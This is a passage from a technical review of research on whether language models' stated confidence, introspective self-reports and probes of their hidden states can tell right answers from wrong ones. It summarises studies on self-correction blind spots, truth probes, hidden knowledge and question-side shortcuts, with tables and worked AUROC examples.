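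A model's output probabilities often separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that the spread of their output probabilities is a substantially better guide to whether an answer is right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also found that log-probability distinguished right from wrong answers better than stated confidence in four larger models, including GPT-4o. Stated confidence still helped to predict when those models would decline to answer, even after accounting for log-probability. It therefore contained information that log-probability missed, though not a better estimate of correctness.

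### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it cannot recognise the error, or because nothing prompts it to check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these explanations by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, as a prefill. One item asks for 1 + 1 and supplies the answer 3. Other items contain faulty solutions to school maths problems and to harder ones. If $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of items on which the model goes on to reach the correct answer, then

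$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}.$$

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that did not reason before answering. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4 with a Llama 70B model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces, which are written solutions that include checks and corrections.

| Model | Type of error | Correct after error in user's message | Correct after error in own turn | Blind spot |
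|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Simple answers | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | School maths | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder maths | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Simple answers | 95.8% | 85.0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | School maths | 88.9% | 91.6% | −3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Harder maths | 62.5% | 65.6% | −5% |

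The Llama model that DeepSeek started from had blind spots of 46%, 69% and 32% on the same three sets. Other reasoning models also showed small or negative gaps. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The typical response in several widely used chat datasets contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction, while the typical example in two datasets of reasoning traces contains 30 or more. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of those traces involved maths, so the model probably learned a habit of checking rather than new facts about the problems.

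Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without further training, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently reach the right answer once they began revising. This doesn't show they had detected the error beforehand, because "Wait" itself prompts revision and every item in the benchmark contains an error.

Comparing errors in the user's message with errors in the model's own turn has a similar weakness. An error in the user's message gives the model a new turn to respond in, while an error in its own turn may look like the end of a completed reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role label from that of the position in the conversation. The score also counts correct final answers, so a model could do well by solving the problem again without locating the mistake.

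Inserted errors also differ from a model's own. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models were able to correct the errors they caught. For the rest, either they lacked the necessary knowledge or the new presentation failed to bring it out. The 64.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many natural errors a model could catch by treating its answer as someone else's.

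A reasoning model can also draw on its written reasoning when it reports its confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then its confidence, with each step depending on the text before it. If the reasoning contains a failed check or a change of mind, the model can lower its confidence based on text that any reader could see.

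### What a correct self-report shows

An accurate self-report doesn't prove that a model used internal information, since an outsider might have reached the same conclusion. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines introspection as a model correctly reporting a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not report correctly.

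Binder and colleagues tested how well models predict their own behaviour. Each question described a prompt and asked for a property of the response the model would give, such as its second character or whether a number would be even. They fine-tuned Llama 70B on such questions about itself, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Neither model could reason in writing before replying, and the test used types of prompt absent from the fine-tuning data. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour. Other pairs of models gave similar results. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by additional fine-tuning, its predictions about itself shifted to match.

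*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections. Models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection, and a model might predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in other ways. The first objection limits the result considerably. Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as always giving the most common response, and fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's average accuracy in predicting its own behaviour only from 32.6% to 49.4%. The result gives little reason to trust what an ordinary chat model says about itself. The experiment with changed behaviour partly answers the second objection, because it compares a model's predictions with its own earlier and later behaviour.

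Llama's advantage could come from computing the response it would give and then reading off the second character, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. GPT-4o cannot do this because it lacks Llama's weights. Self-simulation would let a model predict what it would write, but not whether it is true. In the Eiffel Tower example, a model could predict perfectly that it would answer "1899" without any signal that the date was wrong. The models also struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not carry over to related tasks.

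Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even a real advantage of this kind is not enough to establish introspection. They accept that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the report depends on features of the hidden states that an observer could not recover from the input. But a language model uses hidden states for every task, including tasks that are not considered introspection, such as labelling a film review as positive. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order process, which takes another of the model's computations as input and can fail separately from it. For example, the answer might be right while the confidence is wrong.

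Singh and colleagues' own experiments re-test claims other than those of Binder and colleagues. In one, Llama 3.1 models saw sentences with labels derived from their own hidden states and had to label new sentences. The original labels came from a probe for ethical violations, so a model could succeed by judging the sentences rather than its hidden states. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels, accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common label. This undermines the original evidence, but the shuffled-label version is a demanding test of introspection, because a model might have access to some meaningful internal signals and still be unable to report its position along an arbitrary direction.

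In the other experiment, models had to detect whether researchers had added a concept vector to their hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B detected some of these changes with few false alarms, but could not reliably distinguish them from prompts that told the model to be obsessed with the concept. They may have been detecting that something was unusual, whether it came from the vector or the prompt.

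Singh and colleagues rightly warn against inferring a mechanism from behaviour, but both conditions in their argument need refining. They define privileged access in terms of mutual information, requiring the text $t$ to carry little information about the label $y$ and the hidden states $h$ to carry a lot. The data processing inequality rules this out in an unaltered model. The condition makes sense if it refers to usable information, meaning that an observer without the model's weights cannot work out the label from the text. An observer with a copy of the weights would have the same access as the model.

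The requirement for a second-order process is too easy to meet if it means only a computation on the results of another, since every transformer layer after the first does that. Separability is harder to meet because an intervention should be able to disrupt the report while leaving the answer intact. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that disturbing prefrontal regions of the human brain can disrupt confidence in this way. But if Yeung and Summerfield are right that the same systems make and evaluate a decision, the separation may be incomplete even in people. A monitor doesn't need strong introspection. A report that came from ordinary processing would still help to catch wrong answers if it reliably differed between right and wrong ones.

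### Unreported signals and guessed reports

A model could state high confidence even when a probe on its hidden states predicts an error. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in the hidden states and stated confidence along another. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. In their study of abstention, Kumaran and colleagues likewise concluded that stated confidence and log-probability each captured only part of a richer internal representation.

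The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model has checked its answer when its confidence depends only on the question. Suppose a model states 30% confidence for every question about obscure award winners and 90% for every question about capital cities. On a test that mixes the two, its confidence could rank right answers above wrong ones quite well, even though it would have stated the same numbers whatever it answered. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, as Kirin did with a probe, would reveal this problem.

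## Probes for the truth of a model's own answers

A probe can score every answer without relying on the model's self-reports, even for a chat model whose stated confidence is always near 100%. But a probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples in its training set, so the meaning of a high AUROC depends on how the researchers chose those examples.

### Building a probe

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets with reference answers, including trivia, maths problems, common-sense reasoning and film reviews to classify. The models generated answers of any length, using greedy decoding. For example, a model asked for the capital of Connecticut might write a whole sentence that names Hartford and then describes the city.

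An automatic rule or another language model then compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it right or wrong. Matching strings takes little compute, but it would mark "NYC" wrong if the reference answer were "New York City". *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the judge to reduce such mistakes. Orgad and colleagues leave out refusals, which are easy to recognise and would make the probe look better than it is.

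The next choice is which hidden state to probe. A 50-token reply from a 32-layer model has 1,600 of them. Most studies read the last token of the answer. Orgad and colleagues argue that in a long reply this position can miss the part that matters. They read the exact answer tokens, which are the ones that, if altered, would change whether the answer is right. In the example these are the tokens of "Hartford", and in practice another language model identifies them. To choose a layer, the researchers try every layer and keep the best one on a separate set of validation questions.

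Training the probe takes little computation. Logistic regression, the formula given earlier, is standard, but simpler methods often work as well. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers separately, then scored each new answer by which average it was closer to. When they first used the labels to reduce the hidden states to a few dimensions, this rule came within 0.02 AUROC of logistic regression in nine models. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC obtained with the full training set.

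The test questions must not reuse facts from the training examples, because the probe itself could memorise them. If a training example says that Jane Austen wrote *Emma*, the probe could use that fact on a test question about the same book. Gekhman and colleagues therefore allow no subject or answer to appear in both sets. A harder test applies the trained probe to a different kind of task, such as maths after training on trivia. Success would suggest that the probe had found something more general than a pattern specific to one dataset.

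### Supplied statements and generated answers

Early probes judged ready-made statements rather than a model's own answers. The classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 did this with an average accuracy between 71% and 83%, according to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024).

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels altogether. They wrote each question in two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and trained a probe to give the versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

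$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. The other term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does any other property that one version has and its partner lacks, such as agreeing with a person quoted in the prompt. The formula also doesn't show which end of the resulting direction means "true". On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Cho and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.85 for this method in four models. Probes trained with labels reached 0.80 to 0.94.

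Both lines of work judged text that the researchers had supplied. Under forced decoding, the same text produces the same hidden states whoever wrote it, but supplied falsehoods and a model's own mistakes tend to be different kinds of error. A supplied falsehood such as "Paris is the capital of Japan" usually contains a word to which the model assigns a very low probability. When a model answers wrongly under greedy decoding, each word is the one it rated most likely at that point. A probe that had learned to detect unlikely words could therefore do very well on supplied statements and badly on the model's own mistakes.

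Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested whether the earlier findings on supplied statements extend to text that models generate. They made the supplied statements harder by drawing plausible true and false sentences from tables of data, and they built other true-false sets from question-answering collections, with contents that depended on the model under test. The earlier findings held only partly in two open-weight models, and getting the probes to generalize to text generated by language models remained difficult. A high score on supplied statements is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect a model's own errors.

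### Exact answer tokens and transfer

Orgad and colleagues both trained and tested their probes on generated answers. The table gives AUROCs for the two chat models on three datasets. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to when a gender stereotype suggests the wrong person. "Best output score" is the highest result for each dataset among P(True) and several ways of combining token scores.

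| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe at end of question | Probe at last answer token | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
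| Llama-3-8B, maths | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer did best in all six rows, though on trivia with Llama-3-8B it beat the best output score by only 0.04. A probe at the last token did worse than the best output score in two rows. The middle columns show that Mistral's trivia probe already had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, before there was any answer to judge. The signal was strong just after the prompt, weakened as the reply went on, and peaked at the exact answer. Part of the final score of 0.85 may therefore reflect what the probe could have predicted from the question alone, so the rise from 0.76 is better evidence of information about the answer.

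Some conclusions depend less on position. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which covered 12 models, found the same main trends in hidden representations from just before the answer, the end of the exact answer and the end of the whole reply.

Probes transferred much less well between tasks. Orgad and colleagues applied each dataset's probe to the other nine and found that most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this scoring was generous because it counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as if it had ranked them forwards. The AUROCs were also only slightly higher than that of the best token score, which needs no training. Probes transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one. A more cautious reading is that each probe learned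 a mixture of clues, and that only the general uncertainty visible in the output probabilities was common to most tasks.

To examine the errors more closely, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, such as the same wrong answer at least half the time, or more than ten different answers. Probes on the greedy answer's hidden states identified questions with many different answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. For questions with one consistent wrong answer, the AUROCs were 0.59 to 0.67. Hidden states thus reveal that a model is guessing much more readily than that it has settled on a false answer.

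Orgad and colleagues also used the same 30 answers to test their probe within each question, choosing the answer it rated highest instead of the greedy answer. With Mistral-7B's chat version, this raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. Some of the largest gains, 30 to 40 percentage points, came on trivia questions where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The greedy answer to such a question is nearly always wrong, so almost any other method of choosing has room to gain. Still, the probe had to find the rare correct answer among many copies of the wrong one, and it could not rely on topic or difficulty, which are the same for all 30 answers.

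### Hidden knowledge

The result suggests that a model can have the means to recognise an answer it seldom gives. Gekhman and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$. A method $S$ gives each answer a score, and the model's knowledge according to that method is the share of pairs it ranks correctly:

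$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

$K$ is an AUROC computed separately for each question. A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it may use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

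One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus built by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how three methods scored Gemma-2-9B's answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
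| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so $K = 1$, although the model would most likely have written "BMW". But all the probe's scores are below 0.5, so an alarm with that cut-off would have rejected the right answers along with the wrong ones. Knowledge in this sense is an ability to compare candidate answers, which doesn't always help a monitor that has only one answer to check.

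The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing its correct greedy answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. They reasoned that questions about facts the model lacks can't train the probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

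The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B, an average of 40%. The gap was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B, which was tested with 200 answers per question. When none of the 1,000 samples was right, the researchers added the reference answer to the list, and in 9% of all questions the probe then ranked it above every wrong answer.

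The cases just described are evidence that the probe learned more than how to tell greedy answers from high-temperature ones, which is how its training pairs differed, because those reference answers were too improbable to appear in 1,000 attempts. The size of the gap is less certain. The definition in principle covers every possible external score, but the study tried three: the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). P(True) was the best of them throughout, and without it Llama's gap would have been considerably larger. The probe also benefited from training on labelled answers, which the output scores did not have. The 40% advantage is therefore only over those three scores, and a better way of using the output could narrow it.

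Using the hidden knowledge to select answers improved accuracy only modestly. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative improvement of 12%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have raised accuracy to 44.3%. Many correct samples may have been lucky guesses, with no signal in the model that they were right, or the probe may have failed to detect the signal.

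*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a related result for numbers. Linear models trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models' written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The hidden states therefore contain useful information that the written answers leave out, though not necessarily the statistics themselves. A linear model could estimate a region's unemployment rate from related facts that the language model does not combine in that way.

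### Comparisons with output probabilities

Whether probes of hidden states outperform methods that use the output depends heavily on the questions. Cho and colleagues compared the two on TruthfulQA, using the dataset's own correct and incorrect answers instead of generated ones. Across four models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for the output methods. The output methods included P(True), the uncertainty of the next token, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. On three ordinary question sets, covering school science, common sense and fact-checking, the probes' advantage almost disappeared. P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on these sets in Qwen2-7B, and the rule that compares distances to the two averages scored 0.91 to 0.97.

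Misconceptions are a special case because a model gives high probability to what people are likely to write. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles, a model may well give "you'll get arthritis" a high probability, so a score derived from that probability will favor the false answer. On ordinary questions, the more probable answer is usually the true one. Even on TruthfulQA, it is unclear how much of a disadvantage output-based scores have, because Cho and colleagues report two values for P(True) in Qwen2-7B, 0.64 in one comparison and 0.48 in another.

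A stronger baseline can overturn such a comparison. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, first reported a large advantage for hidden states in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50 multiple-choice questions, subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong options $W_i$ from the one for the correct option $a_i$, and averaged the differences:

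$$d = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \Big( h(q_i, a_i) - \frac{1}{|W_i|} \sum_{w \in W_i} h(q_i, w) \Big).$$

To answer a new question, they chose the option whose hidden state extended furthest along $d$. The subtraction is essential. When they instead subtracted the hidden state for a question with no answer, the direction was more consistent across questions but worse than log-probability at choosing answers. It mostly marked whether any answer was present.

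With the right subtraction, accuracy on science and general-knowledge questions was up to 32 percentage points higher than with log-probability. When used to detect wrong answers to science questions in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. However, the log-probability baseline scored each option separately as a continuation of the question, so the model couldn't compare the options as it can when it sees them all together, each with a letter.

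Armstrong and colleagues have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The new abstract covers 12 models instead of five and adds output baselines with lettered options. The direction now scores below the best of these baselines everywhere except on TruthfulQA, an exception that agrees with what Cho and colleagues found. The original gains over log-probability may have been measured correctly, but they largely reflected a poor way of asking the model for its choice.

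The original version also tested the direction on free-form answers, without success. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five generated answers to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% of greedy decoding. Picking a correct answer whenever one was available would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference in format between short multiple-choice options and full sentences, which is plausible given how much the choice of token mattered in Orgad and colleagues' results.

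A fairer design gives the hidden states and the output the same training, then tests whether the two together do better than the output alone. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this with a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to a combination of output signals raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, because the baseline was already close to perfect. All four gains were statistically significant, but far smaller than a comparison with raw log-probability would suggest. Simple features of the prompt can also be a strong baseline. Kazei found that hidden states improved on their accuracy in predicting correctness by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise.

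### One direction or many

Cho and colleagues did not find a single truth direction that a probe could learn from one dataset and use on all the others. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary question sets. On HaluEval, whose examples also contain a source passage, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they mostly ranked wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99 there, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA.

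Armstrong and colleagues had reported the same geometry in the original version of their paper. The directions they calculated from science questions, school biology questions and TruthfulQA mostly had cosine similarities close to zero (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). They concluded that models represent several distinct notions of correctness. Their transfer results cast doubt on this for at least one pair. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction from science questions improved accuracy on biology by 20 percentage points over log-probability, while the direction from biology questions brought no improvement. The biology direction came from a small and noisy set of examples, and a badly estimated direction in a space of 1,536 dimensions will be nearly perpendicular to almost any other, whatever the model represents.

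Probes generalize better when they are trained on several datasets at once. When Cho and colleagues tested such probes on datasets they had not seen, the average AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five chat models, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for probes trained on a single dataset. The three GPT-2 models barely improved. Directions that work across datasets therefore exist in the chat models, but training on one dataset doesn't isolate them, because many other clues predict the labels equally well within it. Joint training stops a probe from relying on clues that hold in only one of the datasets, but the probe can still rely on a clue they all share, such as how familiar the subject is.

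### Recall or truth

The main rival explanation for successful truth probes is that they detect the model's familiarity with a subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, which often coincides with a correct answer.

Their example compares two mistakes. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess "Portland" to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that knows a lot about Barack Obama may say he was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. It would use the same kind of stored association to answer correctly that he lived and studied in Chicago. If hidden states reflect the use of a stored association, those for the Obama mistake should resemble those for a correct answer, while those for the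 Johnston guess should differ. If hidden states reflect truth, those for both mistakes should differ from those for correct answers.

To sort errors into these two kinds, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts of this form. For each one they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the distribution over next tokens changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then tested how well several methods could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers:

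| Method | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

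Unassociated errors were easy to detect, even without a probe. The subject's Wikipedia page views alone gave an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama. For associated errors, page views and answer probability were useless, and the probes were not much better. Most errors in this test set were unassociated, so if the two kinds were not separated, a detector of obscure subjects could look like a detector of falsehoods. Associated errors made up a larger share of errors on popular subjects. Among the least-read third or so of subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated.

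The hidden states show the same division. At layer 25 of Llama-3-8B, hidden states for unassociated errors had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that when the model retrieves little about a subject, the wording shared by the prompts dominates the hidden state. When it retrieves a lot, the hidden state points in a direction specific to the subject, whether or not the retrieved fact answers the question.

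Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. After fine-tuning on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new prompts that had led to such errors. It refused 28% of prompts that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of prompts it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Fine-tuning on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for prompts that had led to them to only 33%.

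The design is partly circular, since the researchers used the model's reliance on the subject to define the groups and then found that the groups differed in it. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results, and offer tests that corrupt the subject's hidden states as independent support. But those states can affect the prediction only through attention, so the two kinds of test overlap. The probes' failure is harder to explain by circularity, because a strong signal of truth would have separated true from false answers even in groups matched for reliance on the subject.

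The results don't rule out such a signal. The AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors is well above chance and 0.20 higher than the AUROC for answer probability, so something in the hidden state distinguishes some of these errors. The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), concluded that models encode only patterns of recall, not truthfulness. The current version says hidden states "primarily" reflect recall, which fits the numbers better.

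The conclusion is also limited because the analysis uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which can't reflect the finished answer. Gekhman and colleagues measured the hidden state after the answer. They compared candidate answers to the same question, so familiarity with the question's subject can't explain the differences they found. Candidates such as "BMW" may still differ in how well they fit the subject, so a finer recall signal could explain some of their success.

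The TruthfulQA results are the hardest to reconcile with the recall account. A popular misconception is a strong association, yet the probes of Cho and colleagues separated misconceptions from true answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. Both answers in each pair were to the same question, so the probes could not rely on topic or difficulty. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.54, and a probe still reached 0.926 on rewordings it had not seen. But the answers were supplied to the models, not generated by them, and the poor transfer to other datasets suggests that the probes learned something particular to this one. For instance, they might have learned to recognise how popular myths sound, which is a real property of the answers but would be a good guide to truth only where the false answers are myths.

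### Neither true nor false

The guess about Brenda Johnston raises a problem for any probe with two classes. The statement that she was born in Portland is true or false in the world, but it is neither for a model that has stored no information for or against it. If a probe must label such statements "true" or "false", the label will depend on the probe's training examples.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose adding a third class for statements that are neither true nor false to the model. For examples, they wrote statements about invented things, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. They trained probes to distinguish the three classes in 16 open-weight models. The hidden states contained a third signal, distinct from those for true and false statements. The signals for truth and falsehood were not always opposites,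 as they would be if a single direction encoded truth. A low score for "true" may therefore mean only that the model has no information, which a monitor should treat differently from evidence that the answer is wrong.

A third class would fit the findings of Cheang and colleagues well, since their unassociated errors are answers for which the model had little to recall. It would not help with the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, which such a probe could still classify as true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also supplied their statements instead of having the model generate them. A name absent from the model's training data may be easier to detect in a supplied statement than in a fluent answer that the model completed with its own most probable guess.

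## Separating knowledge about the answer from features of the question and the text

A probe can predict correctness well just by telling hard questions from easy ones, without evaluating any answer. Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 450 | 50 |
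| Hard questions | 150 | 350 |

A probe that reads only difficulty gives every easy question the same high score and every hard question the same low one. To find its AUROC, draw one right and one wrong answer at random. The right answer belongs to an easy question with probability 450/600 = 0.75, and the wrong one to a hard question with probability 350/400 = 0.875. The probe therefore ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.75 × 0.875 ≈ 0.656. Both answers have the same difficulty with probability 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875 ≈ 0.313, and such ties count as half, so

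$$\text{AUROC} = 0.656 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.313 \approx 0.81.$$

Many published truth probes score about as well as this one. But if the model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, this probe gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC over such pairs is 0.5. It could help a monitor decide which questions to send to a person, but it could not help the monitor choose between two answers to the same question.

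### Question-side and model-side information

Many features of a question besides its difficulty can predict whether a model will answer correctly, including its format and topic. Guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, and a model may know more science than history. Flaws in a dataset can also make correctness easier to predict. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of a dataset that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field and so counts his other fields as wrong answers. A probe can then learn that answers to this type of question are often marked wrong. Kazei describes a similar problem with tests that combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe can succeed on such a test by detecting that a question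 mentions 2025. Kazei's test set therefore also includes obscure questions about earlier events, which the model often gets wrong.

Seo and colleagues call all such clues question-side information, because any model that reads the question could use them. Model-side information depends on the particular model, for example on whether it has stored the needed fact. By this standard, some tests of self-knowledge don't measure it. The SelfAware dataset tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?", but the correct label is the same for every model, regardless of what the model knows.

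To estimate the question-side share, Seo and colleagues pass each question through sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters. They train a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. The encoder has no access to LLaMA's hidden states and is too small to know many facts, so its success should come from the question alone. They then subtract:

$$A_{\text{model side}} \approx A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{question encoder}},$$

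where each $A$ is an AUROC and the probe is a small neural network that reads LLaMA's hidden state before it answers. They repeated the measurement after removing yes-or-no questions, or after dividing the data so that test topics did not appear in training.

| Test set | Question encoder | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.575 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
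| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no yes-or-no questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68–0.70 | 0.806 | 0.10–0.12 |
| HotpotQA, no yes-or-no questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, the encoder had no access to the model but still achieved most of the probe's advantage over guessing. Removing shortcuts lowered the probe's score on every dataset but never eliminated its advantage. The paper gives two different values for the encoder on HotpotQA, and its reported difference of 0.085 for the original Mintaka doesn't match its own scores, but neither discrepancy changes this pattern.

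It is harder to say how much of the remainder is model-side information, because AUROCs are not additive. Suppose two independent signals, each with normally distributed scores, have AUROCs of 0.76. Together they reach 0.84, so subtraction gives the second signal a contribution of only 0.08, although on its own it beats guessing by 0.26. Subtraction can also overestimate the model-side information. A tiny encoder may not detect that a singer is obscure, while any large language model would. The singer's obscurity is then counted as information about LLaMA.

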